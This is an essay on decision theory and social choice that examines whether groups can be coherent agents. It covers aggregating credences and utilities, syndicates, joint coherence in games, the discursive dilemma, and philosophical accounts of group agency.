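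Several theorems show that the difficulty is general. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, considered groups that form their beliefs only from their members' beliefs and their values only from their members' values. They proved that if such a group keeps every belief that all its members share, and never picks an option when another is better for everyone, one member must dictate the group's beliefs. In 1989, Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish reached a similar conclusion about two decision makers. In 1995, Philippe Mongin proved an impossibility result in Leonard Savage's framework, where credences and utilities both come from preferences among acts.

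Harsanyi's theorem helps to explain these results. It can be applied to whole plans as well as to lotteries, and a group that satisfies the Pareto condition must then rank plans by a weighted sum of its members' expected utilities, each calculated with that member's own credences. Give Arthur and Basil equal weight, and consider the state in which Arthur is the stronger man. Arthur's credence in it is 0.9 and Basil's is 0.1, so in this state the sum counts Arthur's payoffs nine times as heavily as Basil's. A victory for Arthur contributes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5), or 0.4. In the state in which Basil is stronger, the weights reverse, and a victory for Arthur contributes −4.4. (The theorems consider every way of assigning outcomes to states, including a duel won by the weaker man.)

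So the pair would rank Arthur's victory above peace in one state and below it in the other. A single utility function can't do this, because it gives an outcome the same value in every state. Changing the men's overall weights doesn't help, because Arthur's weight relative to Basil's is still 81 times as great in the first state as in the second, unless one of the men has no weight.

The same calculation shows why the problem doesn't arise in the easier cases. If the men had the same credences, their relative weights would be the same in every state. If they had the same utilities, the relative weights wouldn't matter, so Acme's board could satisfy the Pareto condition at any one time by averaging. Two men who stand to lose 4 between them can seem to gain as a pair because, in each state, the sum gives most of the weight to the man who would win.

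### Which agreements should a group respect?

Mongin called agreement of this kind *spurious unanimity*. Arthur and Basil agree to fight only because they disagree about both who should win and who will. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that a group need not follow its members' shared preference in such cases. They replace the Pareto condition with a *restricted* one, which applies only when all members agree on how likely each option is to produce each outcome.

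From this they derive a weighted sum of utilities, as Harsanyi did, and also a weighted sum of credences. The second result is surprising because the restricted condition doesn't mention events about which people disagree. The proof begins with an event that every member thinks is 50% likely. Each member is indifferent between winning a prize if it happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. The group must be indifferent too, so its credence must be 50%. Further steps extend this to a weighted sum for all events. With equal weights, Arthur and Basil as a pair have a credence of 1/2 in each man's victory and value either victory at −2, so they call off the duel.

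But a group that averages credences is vulnerable to the stockbroker. Dietrich shows this with another version of the duel, in which Basil doesn't mind dying and may have a better weapon. Both men want to fight, before and after they learn that Basil's weapon is no better than Arthur's. The table gives the pair's expected utility from fighting, where calling off the duel is worth 0.

| How the pair forms its credences | Before the news | After the news | What conditionalizing gives |
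|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | −0.75 | −0.19 | +0.08 |
| Geometric pooling | −0.74 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

The averaging pair judges in advance that the duel would be worth fighting if the weapons were equal, but rejects it after learning that they are, while the geometric pair does what it planned.

A shared credence can also conceal disagreement. In Dietrich's example, some people believe that Brexit will harm the British economy because they think the government's advisers said so and trust them. Others believe it because they think the advisers denied it and are wrong. Similarly, half of Acme's board gets most of its 5/9 from the chance that only the anvils succeed, and the other half from the chance that only the balloons do. This makes it less strange that the board would not buy the ticket under the geometric rule.

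People can also agree because each lacks information that the others have. The two doctors who each had a credence of 0.75 in a disease would have had 0.9 if they had compared results. If treatment is worthwhile only above 0.8, both prefer not to treat, and the restricted condition requires the pair to prefer this too. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that the restricted condition can bind a group to a preference that every member would give up if they pooled their private information.

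Dietrich therefore weakens the condition again, so that a group must follow a unanimous preference only when its members agree about every probability. He proves that a group can then maximize expected utility and update by conditionalization. He also shows that if the group's preferences must vary smoothly with its members' preferences, it has to add their utilities and pool their credences geometrically. So a group can be fully rational, provided that it may sometimes reject a preference that all its members share.

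Other economists keep more of the original condition. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, require both unanimity and the existence of a single belief that could justify the choice for everyone, even if nobody holds it. The duel fails this test because no credence in Arthur's victory is both above 5/6 and below 1/6. If Arthur sells Basil an umbrella because Basil hates getting wet, the sale passes even if they disagree about the forecast, since they could have made the same sale while agreeing about it. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* proposes counting only agreement that rests on beliefs society can regard as reasonable, which leads back to averaging utilities and credences separately.

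One can also require a group to respect unanimity only among people with the same tastes. According to *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that a group which meets this condition must add its members' utilities and hold only beliefs that are weighted averages of theirs. Acme's board members have the same tastes, so the condition would forbid them to pool their beliefs geometrically. They have to choose between following a shared judgement now and keeping to their plans later.

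All these conditions assume that we can separate what people believe from what they want. Dietrich points out that choices don't let us do this unless each outcome has the same value in every state. Suppose Arthur thinks he has an even chance of winning, but losing to a man who really is stronger would bother him less, so he values that loss at −0.9 instead of −5. He will still fight, and we might wrongly attribute his choice to overconfidence.

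### Members who bet with one another

Some groups can satisfy the full Pareto condition by dividing money in the right way. Economists call a group a *syndicate* if its members make a risky decision together and share the proceeds. In *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy*, Wilson (1967) found a case in which a syndicate acts as if it were one person, whose credences and attitude to risk combine those of its members. He published a general theory of syndicates in 1968.

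The clearest case involves members with exponential utility, u(x) = −e^(−x/τ), where x is money and τ is the person's *risk tolerance*. Someone with a higher τ will take larger gambles, and how rich they are makes no difference. The members should divide the money so that no other division would be better for all of them. For this, the quantity

λᵢ · pᵢ(s) · (1/τᵢ) · e^(−xᵢ/τᵢ)

must be the same for every member i in any given state s. It is the value to that member of an extra dollar in s, multiplied by a weight λᵢ that reflects how good a deal the member has negotiated. Solving for each share xᵢ and adding up the shares shows that the common value is proportional to

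e^(−y/T) · p₁(s)^(τ₁/T) · … · pₙ(s)^(τₙ/T),

where y is the total money and T is the sum of the risk tolerances. This is what an extra dollar would be worth to one person with exponential utility and risk tolerance T. That person's credences are the members' credences pooled geometrically, with each member weighted by his or her share of the total risk tolerance.

Suppose Dora has credence 0.9 that a field contains oil, Emil has 0.5, and they are equally tolerant of risk. The square root of 0.9 × 0.5 is about 0.67. For their credences that there is no oil, the square root of 0.1 × 0.5 is about 0.22. The ratio is three to one, so together they act as if they had a credence of 0.75 that the field contains oil, which is higher than the plain average of 0.70.

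Members who tolerate more risk get more weight. In a teaching example, *Ralph's heterogeneous partnership* (2017), Alice expects an investment to return 50 and Ralph expects 60, and both assign it the same variance. His risk tolerance is 500 and hers is 125, so he gets 80% of the weight. By the formula above, the partnership should act as if it expected 58.

Dora and Emil can act on 0.75 without changing their minds by betting with each other first. If each has a risk tolerance of $1,000, Emil agrees to pay Dora $294 if there is oil, and she agrees to pay him $805 if there isn't. By their own credences, she expects to gain about $184 and he expects to gain about $255. Because Dora will now have more money if there is oil than if there isn't, she would pay at most 75 cents for a further small ticket worth $1 if there is oil. Emil, who has bet against oil, would now pay up to 75 cents as well.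 After this side bet, they are not tempted to trade privately at other prices, as the husband and wife who agreed to price rain at 0.4 were.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, because the syndicate ranks only the total amount of money in each state, and the contract settles who gets what. When the field is developed, each member gets half the proceeds plus or minus a payment that depends only on whether there is oil. Wilson's main result connected syndicates with linear contracts of this kind. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983), in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, corrected it by showing that when beliefs differ, linear contracts are sufficient but not necessary for a syndicate.

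With logarithmic utility, the same method gives an ordinary average of credences, weighted by wealth. The stockbroker can't exploit this average because, unlike the board's rule, it gives more weight to whoever has been right, since they have won money from their bets. If the two halves of Acme's board were two equally rich investors, they would bet on the anvils, and when the anvils failed, the doubter would have two thirds of their combined wealth. Their average credence in the balloons, weighted by wealth, would then be 5/9, as conditionalization requires.

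However, the side bet is the sort of agreement that critics of the Pareto condition distrust. It creates no money, and if Dora and Emil had the same credence, whatever it was, they wouldn't both want the bet. It is much less alarming than a duel because the loser loses only a few hundred dollars, but anyone who thinks a group should ignore spurious unanimity can't count Dora and Emil's expected gains from the bet as a benefit to the pair.

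### A committee in which everyone has a veto

Members who can't agree on a contract can still refuse to act without everyone's consent. Pratt and Zeckhauser study groups that share monetary risks and leave the status quo only by unanimous agreement. Suppose Ada and Cleo, whose credences in the launch are 0.4 and 0.9, must both approve any bet with the firm's money. They will buy a $100 launch ticket only for less than $40 and sell one only for more than $90. No bookmaker can make a Dutch book against them, because every bet they accept is favourable by Ada's coherent credences.

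The drawback of this safety is that the pair will neither buy nor sell between $40 and $90. Its preferences there are *incomplete* rather than indifferent, since an extra dollar wouldn't usually change its decision. John Wentworth once argued that such a committee is a counterexample to the view that any agent which avoids exploitation must be maximizing some utility function, but he withdraws the argument in *Why Not Subagents?*

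The essay's example is a pizza that David and John have to share. They swap toppings only if both prefer the new one.

| Topping | Value to David | Value to John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Suppose two members both prefer pepperoni to mushroom but disagree about how anchovy compares with each. No utility function fits their shared preferences if a missing preference means equal utility, because anchovy would have to equal both pepperoni and mushroom. But nobody can take money from the pair through a series of trades that returns it to the pizza it started with, because it only accepts swaps that make both members better off.

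But the pair can do better. Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second, so David's average is 2 and John's is 1.5. If they allowed both swaps, David's average would rise to 2.5 and John's to 2. They would then follow a complete ranking, with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last.

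If they started with anchovy three quarters of the time, David would lose more from this deal than he gained. They could fix this with a lottery. John gives up his veto, and a random draw when they sign the contract gives David a one-in-three chance of losing his. They end up with anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni replaces mushroom, and both averages rise by 0.25. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that whenever preferences are incomplete in this way, such a contract is available, and that the members will have a reason to keep contracting until the group maximizes a single utility function.

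The contract has to be binding, because once David and John have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John would rather use his veto. They also need similar expectations about the offers. If David thinks they will usually start with anchovy and John thinks they will usually start with mushroom, there may be no lottery that both find attractive. The essay suggests that bets or insurance might solve this problem, much as the side bet did for Dora and Emil.

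Wentworth returned to the question after Elliott Thornley proposed using incomplete preferences to design AI agents that would let people shut them down. Critics have replied that the gains from an agreement go to the members who negotiate it, and that a single agent with the same preferences may contain no such members and so have no reason to agree. This is a fair point about a single agent, but it doesn't apply to David and John, who are two people and would each get a better pizza by agreeing.

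The essay poses a similar challenge to economists, most of whom deny that a real market behaves like one agent. If they are right, the traders are missing gains that all of them would welcome, and someone could earn a fee by arranging the contracts. Perhaps nobody has noticed this opportunity, or perhaps the contracts would cost more to write and enforce than they are worth, in which case the traders are sensible to leave their preferences incomplete.

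## What does coherence ask of rivals?

David and John could agree because each wanted a better pizza and neither minded the other getting one. Rivals have less to agree on. When Easwaran and Stern put Nancy, from the opposing party, in Mitch's place, Paul's party still loses a point whatever the stock market does. But if the voters who leave his party go to hers, her party gains the point that his loses, so the two parties together lose nothing. There is a loss only if we count Paul's party alone, which Nancy has no reason to do.

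The fossil hunters Edward and Othniel have a combined loss in accuracy, but neither cares about the other's share. Easwaran and Stern add that there may be a separate irrationality if the "Bone Wars" bankrupt both men and destroy many fossils. Even then, perhaps neither man was irrational if he cared only about his own goals as an inquirer. A person's earlier and later selves can also be rivals. Saul changes his goals drastically on the road to Damascus, and may then see little point in making his beliefs fit the ones he held when he set out.

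Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, instead require the players as a group to avoid sure loss, even if their aims are entirely opposed.

### What a choice reveals

Suppose Edward and Othniel can each send a small or a large crew to dig for bones in the same valley. If both send small crews, the crews work carefully and each man makes $3,000. If only one man sends a large crew, it gets to the best bones first, so he makes $5,000 and his rival makes nothing. If both send large crews, the crews smash much of what they find and each man makes $1,000. The table gives these invented payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Edward's first.

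| | Othniel sends a small crew | Othniel sends a large crew |
|---|---|---|
| Edward sends a small crew | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Edward sends a large crew | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each man does better by sending a large crew, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both send large crews than if both send small ones. Sending a small crew is the cooperative choice.

If Edward sends a small crew rather than a large one, he presumably prefers the payoffs of a small crew, given what he expects Othniel to do. Nau and McCardle infer that he would accept a gamble in which he gives up the payoffs of a large crew and receives those of a small one. He loses $2,000 if Othniel's crew is small (3 − 5) and $1,000 if it is large (0 − 1). The gamble is void if Edward sends a large crew, so he can accept it without revealing his plans.

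An outside observer then chooses a non-negative multiple of each gamble to take. Nau and McCardle imagine that she gives each player a sealed envelope for each of his strategies, with her chosen multiples inside, and that he opens an envelope only if he chooses that strategy. She looks for a combination of multiples that can never lose her money and that makes her money if a particular outcome occurs. An outcome is *jointly coherent* if no such combination exists for it.

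Here she needs only one gamble from each man, at full size.

| Outcome | Edward's gamble | Othniel's gamble | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both crews are small | −$2,000 | −$2,000 | −$4,000 |
| Only Edward's is small | −$1,000 | $0 | −$1,000 |
| Only Othniel's is small | $0 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Both crews are large | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The observer makes money unless both crews are large, and she never loses any. Nau and McCardle prove that every finite game has at least one jointly coherent outcome, so in this game that outcome must be two large crews. Their proof shows that, whatever multiples the observer picks, each player could randomize among his strategies so that his expected loss to her is zero, so she can't make money in every outcome.

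A single agent who owned both crews and wanted the largest total would send two small ones. They bring in $6,000, compared with $5,000 for one of each and $2,000 for two large ones. Only sending two large crews passes the test, and such an agent would like that outcome least, so passing can't show that two rivals amount to one agent.

The observer's profit is a weak argument against cooperating, either way the gambles are sized. After two cooperators pay her $4,000, they have $2,000 left, the same as they would have made with two large crews. If the gambles are a hundredth of that size, they pay her $40 and keep $5,960.

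### Correlated equilibrium

Nau and McCardle's main theorem identifies the jointly coherent outcomes of any finite game. It uses an idea of the game theorist Robert Aumann's. Imagine a mediator who draws an outcome at random, with probabilities that everyone knows, and privately tells each player only his or her own part in it. The probabilities form a *correlated equilibrium* if no player can expect to gain by disobeying while the others obey. In symbols, for every player i and all strategies j and k open to that player,

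Σ π(s) · [uᵢ(j, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(k, s₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum covers the outcomes s in which i plays j. The probability of s is π(s), the other players' part in it is s₋ᵢ, and uᵢ is player i's payoff. The more familiar *Nash equilibrium* is the special case in which the players choose independently.

*Arbitrage and Rational Decisions* (Nau 2025) includes the example of a man who prefers a boxing match and a woman who prefers the ballet, though both would rather go out together than separately. They can flip a coin to decide. If it picks the ballet, he has no reason to go to the boxing, because she won't be there. Following the coin is a correlated equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because their choices depend on the same coin.

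If going together is worth 2 to whoever prefers the event and 1 to the other, and going alone is worth 0, the coin gives each of them 1.5 on average. In one Nash equilibrium, each independently goes to his or her own favourite two thirds of the time. They then meet on only four evenings in nine, and each averages 2/3.

The theorem is that an outcome is jointly coherent if and only if it has positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. The proof that any such outcome is coherent starts from the bracket in the formula, which is the gamble that a player reveals by choosing j when k was available. In a correlated equilibrium, each of these gambles has an expected value of at least zero for the players, and so does any combination of them. But a combination that never pays the players anything, and costs them money in an outcome with positive probability, would have a negative expected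 value, so no such combination is available to the observer. The proof of the converse uses a separating plane, as the proof of the theorem about Consensus did.

The theorem also shows that the test can be lenient. When the man and the woman choose independently, all four outcomes have positive probability, so it is jointly coherent even for him to go alone to the boxing and her to go alone to the ballet. Both would have preferred either evening together.

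### When each expects to outguess the other

The fossil hunters' game doesn't really need a test for groups. A small crew is worse for Edward whatever Othniel does, so no belief about Othniel could justify it, and the observer can profit from Edward alone. Nau and McCardle also discuss a game from the economist Douglas Bernheim in which the observer has to deal with both players. We'll call the row player, whose payoff is listed first, Rita, and the column player Carl.

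| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| Middle | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

Rita should play Top if she expects Carl to play Right. Carl would play Right if he expected Bottom, Rita would play Bottom if she expected Left, and Carl would play Left if he expected Top. Each of these four strategies therefore makes sense for a player who expects to outguess the other.

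The observer leaves the envelopes for Middle and Centre empty. In the others, she asks for one unit of each of the two gambles that compare the chosen strategy with its alternatives. If Rita plays Top and Carl plays Left, Rita loses 5 + 7 = 12 by swapping Middle and Bottom for Top. Carl gains 2 + 7 = 9 by swapping Centre and Right for Left, so the observer makes 3. She also makes 3 at every other corner of the table, 1 if only one of Middle and Centre is played, and nothing if both are. Middle with Centre is therefore the only jointly coherent outcome.

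Rita and Carl can each be coherent at one of the corners, but the observer can profit because they have different expectations about the game, just as the bookmaker profited from Ada and Cleo's different credences in the launch. Joint coherence requires something like Consensus from rivals, since they must choose as if they shared one probability distribution over the outcomes. Aumann assumed a common prior when he argued in 1987 that correlated equilibrium expresses what rationality requires in games. Nau and McCardle instead derive the common prior from the absence of sure losses.

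It is still hard to see why Carl should object to the result. He wins 9 from the observer while Rita loses 12, and he also gets the 7 he hoped for from the game. A single agent who wanted the largest total would not prefer the coherent outcome either, because the payoffs for Middle and Centre add up to 6, while those for every other pair of strategies add up to 7.

### Whose loss is it?

Nau and McCardle add up the gambles from the observer's point of view. They assume that everyone knows the payoffs and that the players can pay her in a currency they value linearly. It then makes no difference to her which player pays. Nau (2011), in *Imprecise Probabilities in Non-cooperative Games*, concludes that players who let her make a riskless profit "have behaved irrationally as a group".

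Easwaran and Stern reject this inference. The observer has one account, but Rita and Carl have separate accounts and don't share the common interest that Gillies required. The observer's certain profit does give them a reason to reconsider, because it shows that their expectations can't both be right. But Carl may reconsider and decide that Rita is wrong.

The other assumptions are also demanding. Nau and McCardle call it unrealistic that players know one another's payoffs exactly. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* (Nau 1992) extends the approach to games where they don't. Even so, real rivals might refuse to offer the bets for fear of revealing information. In the 2011 paper, Nau points out that a bet conditional on a player's own move need not reveal the move. He grants that players may have reasons for secrecy or deception, but says that modelling those reasons would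 require a further game, whose rules the players would somehow have to know. To avoid a regress, he takes the amount that each player is willing to reveal as given. This is a sensible place to start, but it means that a rival who reveals nothing can't fail the test.

*Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium* (Nau and McCardle 1991) discusses the objection that a market in such bets usually doesn't exist. Nau and McCardle reply that if players can't even imagine such a market, it is doubtful that they have the precise common knowledge of payoffs and probabilities that game theorists usually assume. This answers a game theorist who accepts the common knowledge and objects only to the bets. It is less helpful for Edward and Othniel, who might have neither the common knowledge nor the bets.

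### What the gambles leave out

In *Coherent Cooperation*, Nau (2006) explains why cooperation fails the test. The gambles show what a player would gain by changing his own move but not what he would gain if his rival changed. Edward would make $3,000 or $4,000 more if Othniel switched from a large crew to a small one. But each gamble compares two of Edward's payoffs with Othniel's crew held fixed, so these amounts cancel out.

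Nau illustrates this with a "non-dilemma" that produces the same gambles as a prisoner's dilemma. The following payoffs do the same for the fossil hunters.

| | Othniel sends a small crew | Othniel sends a large crew |
|---|---|---|
| Edward sends a small crew | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Edward sends a large crew | 2, 3 | 4, 4 |

A large crew is still better by 2 if the rival's crew is small and by 1 if it is large, so the observer sees the same gambles. But two large crews are now the best outcome for both men. From the gambles alone, she can't tell whether they are ruining each other or doing as well as they can.

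Nau's remedy is to let the players make conditional agreements. Each man names a crew size and also states whether he accepts a proposal that both crews be small. If both accept, a mediator enforces the proposal. If either refuses, they send the crews they named. Suppose both accept, but name large crews in case the other refuses. Neither can gain by refusing, since he would then make at most $1,000 instead of $3,000. Two small crews are now jointly coherent, although each man still wants only his own profit. It also remains jointly coherent for both men to refuse and send large crews, so passing the test doesn't require them to cooperate even when they can. (Reasoning as a team, by asking what the two of them should do, would be a different way to reach the small crews.)

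### Markets without a shared purpose

If somebody can enforce agreements, the observer can also make money when the men are about to send large crews, by offering to arrange the contract for a fee. The contract would raise their total from $2,000 to $6,000, so they would gain by paying her anything up to $4,000. She could win the same amount through the gambles if they cooperated without a contract. More generally, according to Nau's slides for *Imprecise Probabilities in Noncooperative Games*, an outsider can make a riskless profit when people could all do better by trading, provided that the opportunity is public knowledge and transaction costs are low. Whether the two men are exploitable for sending small crews or for sending large ones therefore depends on what agreements they can make.

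In financial markets, traders who seek arbitrage, which is riskless profit from inconsistent prices, tend to remove it. When Ada sold a launch ticket for $40 and Cleo bought the same ticket for $90, the bookmaker kept $50. On an open exchange, a second bookmaker would offer Ada $45, or Cleo would buy from her directly, and the gap would shrink. This can happen even if nobody involved cares about Ada and Cleo's combined wealth. In their 1991 paper, Nau and McCardle expect a few such traders to be enough to drive a whole economy to a state without arbitrage.

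Ada and Cleo can close the gap between their prices by betting with each other, as Dora and Emil did, without either woman changing her mind about the rover. Suppose they too have exponential utility, each with a risk tolerance of $1,000. Cleo will then buy about 1,300 tickets from Ada at about 71 cents each, with each ticket paying $1 if the rover launches. After that, another ticket is worth 71 cents to both of them, so a bookmaker can't profit from the difference in their credences, even though it is as wide as before.

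According to the fundamental theorem of asset pricing, which Nau treats as closely related to the theorem about games, a market offers no arbitrage if and only if one probability distribution makes every asset's price equal to its expected payoff, discounted for interest. Economists call this distribution *risk-neutral*, because the prices would seem fair to someone who had those probabilities and didn't mind risk. To find a trader's own risk-neutral probabilities, we multiply her credence in each state by the value to her of an extra dollar in that state, then rescale so that they add up to 1. Trading makes the traders' risk-neutral probabilities agree, but their credences can still differ widely. Nau and McCardle point out that the same is true of their test for games when the players are risk-averse. Jointly coherent rivals must then share risk-neutral probabilities, but they may disagree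 in their actual beliefs.

The risk-neutral distribution looks like the beliefs of a single investor, but Nau stresses that it need not match any trader's beliefs, or even the average of all the traders' beliefs. It can also change for reasons that would be strange in a person. If a third trader arrives with Ada's credence and the same risk tolerance, the price of a launch ticket falls from 71 cents to about 61, although nobody has learned anything about the rover.

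## When is a group an agent in its own right?

The price of a launch ticket can look like one investor's belief, but nobody holds that belief or tries to keep it consistent with anything. Courts, firms and political parties, by contrast, announce views and give reasons for them, and outsiders expect them to act on those views later. Some philosophers conclude that a few such groups are agents in much the same sense as a person. If so, these groups ought to be coherent for the same reason that Ben ought to be. Philosophers disagree about what a group must do to qualify as an agent.

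### Three judges and one verdict

The best-known argument starts from a puzzle about courts that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified. Three judges must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | No | No |
| Second judge | No | Yes | No |
| Third judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
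| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent. But if the court follows the majority on every question, it holds that there was a contract, that the defendant breached it, and that he isn't liable. Each premise has two votes, but only the third judge accepts both.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the *discursive dilemma*, because it can arise in any group that gives reasons for its decisions. In one example, three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to pay for protection against electrocution. They agree that this is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the protection works, and they can bear the loss. Each worker rejects a different one of these premises, so all three vote against the sacrifice, but each premise has a two-to-one majority. If the group reasons from the premises its majority accepts, it will make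 a sacrifice that none of its members supports.

Credences wouldn't cause this inconsistency at any one time. If we count each judge's yes as 1 and no as 0, the average credence is 2/3 in the contract, 2/3 in the breach and 1/3 in both together, which a single probability function can match. The inconsistency appears only when the court turns those numbers into a yes or a no, as it has to.

### Why a better voting rule won't help

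List and Pettit prove that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. They consider every rule that takes the members' judgments and produces judgments for the group, and they set three conditions:

- *Universal domain*: the rule works for any combination of judgments, as long as each member's own judgments are rational.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which member holds which judgments.
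- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

No rule that meets these conditions always gives the group judgments that are complete, consistent and closed under deduction. (Judgments are complete if they include each proposition or its negation, and closed if they include whatever follows from them.)

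The example of the three judges shows why. Anonymity and systematicity together require the group to treat any two propositions alike if they have the same number of supporters. "There was a contract", "there was a breach" and "there was not both a contract and a breach" have two supporters each, so the court must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them all is inconsistent. So is rejecting them all, because completeness then commits the court to there being no contract, no breach, and both a contract and a breach.

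The same pattern can arise in every larger group with an odd number of members. In a group of five, for example, two members could accept both premises, one only the first, one only the second, and one neither, so each of the three propositions has three supporters. Groups with an even number of members have a simpler problem, because half the members may accept a proposition and half reject it.

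A group therefore has to give something up. To keep its judgments on k questions consistent, it could require a very large majority, accepting only what more than (k − 1)/k of its members accept. Fewer than 1/k of the members would then dissent from each accepted judgment, so at least one member would agree with all of them. Her judgments are consistent, so the group's would be too. But three judges with three questions would need unanimity, so this court would decide nothing.

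A group can also appoint one person to settle any clash. Majority voting may also happen to give consistent results. If an odd number of members can stand in a line so that the supporters of each proposition are all on one side of its opponents, the majority view on every question is the view of the person in the middle, so the group's views are consistent if that person's are.

Many groups instead vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion from the results. The court would then find the defendant liable. This procedure breaks systematicity, because the votes on liability no longer count. The group must also agree on which propositions are the premises. If the same judges voted first on the contract and then on liability, they would have to conclude that there was no breach. Consistency requires the court to drop one of the three majority views but doesn't determine which.

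Hart (2017), in *Attitude Aggregation for Democratically Structured Groups*, avoids the theorem by asking what a rational outsider would believe if her evidence were all and only the members' honest testimony. If the members have equal standing, those beliefs are the group's beliefs. On this account a group's attitudes are coherent by definition, so inconsistent votes have simply failed to express those attitudes.

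### Groups that discipline themselves

Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that any group with a purpose will face the dilemma sooner or later, even if it never votes on premises and conclusions together, because its past decisions limit what it can consistently decide next. His example is a political party with policies on taxes and spending, but a firm can face the same problem.

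Suppose a firm's three directors vote against borrowing in March and for a new factory in June. In September they vote against cutting other spending, which is the only remaining way to pay for the factory. Each vote is two to one. Gail wants the factory and would pay for it with cuts. Hugo wants no borrowing, no factory and no cuts. Iris would borrow to build the factory and leave other spending alone. Each director has a workable plan, but together their votes commit the firm to a factory it can't pay for.

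A firm that acted this way would be bad at making money, and nobody would believe its announcements. Pettit concludes that a group with a purpose is under great pressure to "collectivize reason". Such a group must sometimes let its earlier judgments settle a new question, whatever the current majority thinks. It may occasionally revise an old policy, but its commitments would mean nothing if it did so every time.

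On his view, a group that has a shared purpose and disciplines itself in this way is an agent in its own right. Its judgments and intentions stay coherent over time, as a person's do, and they can differ sharply from those of its members, as in the case of the pay rise. A shared purpose is necessary but not sufficient. Pedestrians on the same street are not an agent because they have no common purpose. Friends planning a holiday are an agent if they keep track of what they have decided, and so is the firm if its directors notice the clash in September and change one of the policies.

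But suppose the directors don't care about the clash and never have cared about such things. Then the firm is no agent at all, rather than an irrational one, and a norm that binds only agents doesn't bind it. It would be odd if a firm could escape criticism by being incoherent enough. Pettit requires rationality only within feasible limits and under favourable conditions, so an agent can make mistakes, but at some point a group is too disorganized to count as making a mistake.

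Pettit's own argument suggests a way round this. The directors have a reason to make their policies fit together because the firm will otherwise fail to achieve its aims. They have this reason before they have disciplined themselves, and so before the firm is an agent on Pettit's account. The firm becomes an agent because they act on the reason, so its agency can't be what gave them the reason.

Others doubt that the dilemma reveals a new agent. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, denies that these results show a group's agency to be irreducible to that of its members. He also challenges the idea that all agency is rational. If he is right about this, the firm could be an agent however muddled its policies are. One can also accept that the workers' group decides what no worker favours and still think that only the workers, their votes and their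 procedure are involved.

### Deliberating from one point of view

Rovane (2014), in *Group Agency and Individualism*, finds it peculiar to start with voting and then repair it. People who vote the same way often have different reasons, so there is no particular reason to expect a group's votes on different questions to fit together. She asks instead how one person manages to be rational. A person who deliberates resolves conflicts among her beliefs, ranks her priorities, identifies her options, and works out what all her thoughts together support. A group can do the same if its members pool every relevant consideration and reason from all of them, including those they would personally dismiss.

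Rovane describes how her philosophy department reconsidered the requirements for its doctorate. She wanted no requirements except the dissertation, while some colleagues wanted examinations, logic or two foreign languages. In the meeting, they had to weigh all these views together. For example, they had to consider whether, if a language examination is useless unless it demands real proficiency, the same is true of logic. If they had simply voted, the director of graduate studies could only have told students that a majority wanted each rule, for various reasons. Rovane's other example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Its scientific director, Robert Oppenheimer, told the scientists to work out together at joint meetings what all their findings meant, rather than arrive with conclusions to defend.

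In *The Bounds of Agency*, Rovane takes a commitment to overall rational unity to define a person. By this condition, a group is an agent in its own right if its members reason together rather than merely count votes. A project that needs many people gives them a reason to take on the commitment, but sharing the project isn't sufficient, since they still have to deliberate as one. They don't need to have the same personal views about the project. Rovane took part in her department's deliberations because she thought it better for the department to exist and act rationally than for her to get her way.

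As a result, when Rovane reasons on the department's behalf, she regards those thoughts as the department's and not her own. She denies that a human being is automatically one agent, whereas List and Pettit hold in *Group Agency* (2011) that human beings remain whole agents whatever groups they join. Rovane imagines a student from a very traditional immigrant home who attends an elite public high school in New York, and who may literally deliberate from one point of view at home and from another at school.

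Disagreement between the two points of view would then be no more of a fault than disagreement between two people. That is easy to accept if the student has one opinion about literature at home and another at school, but harder if she promises her parents to be home at six and her teacher to stay until eight.

The account also has trouble with the two trading desks that never compared their positions. By its standard, the desks were not one agent because they did not deliberate together, so their bets broke no norm of a single agent. But the owners complained that the desks should have talked. Rovane can reply that the owners had good reason to want the desks to become one agent. That is true, but the complaint then depends on the owners' interests rather than on an agency the desks already had.

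### Commitments, plans and teams

Margaret Gilbert's condition is *joint commitment*. People are jointly committed when each has openly expressed a readiness to be committed together with the others, and all of them know this. Two people out for a walk can meet this condition. Neither can then cancel the walk alone, and each may complain if the other wanders off. They don't need to care about each other's welfare or have the same reasons for walking. People can also commit themselves to believing something as a body, even if none of them believes it privately.

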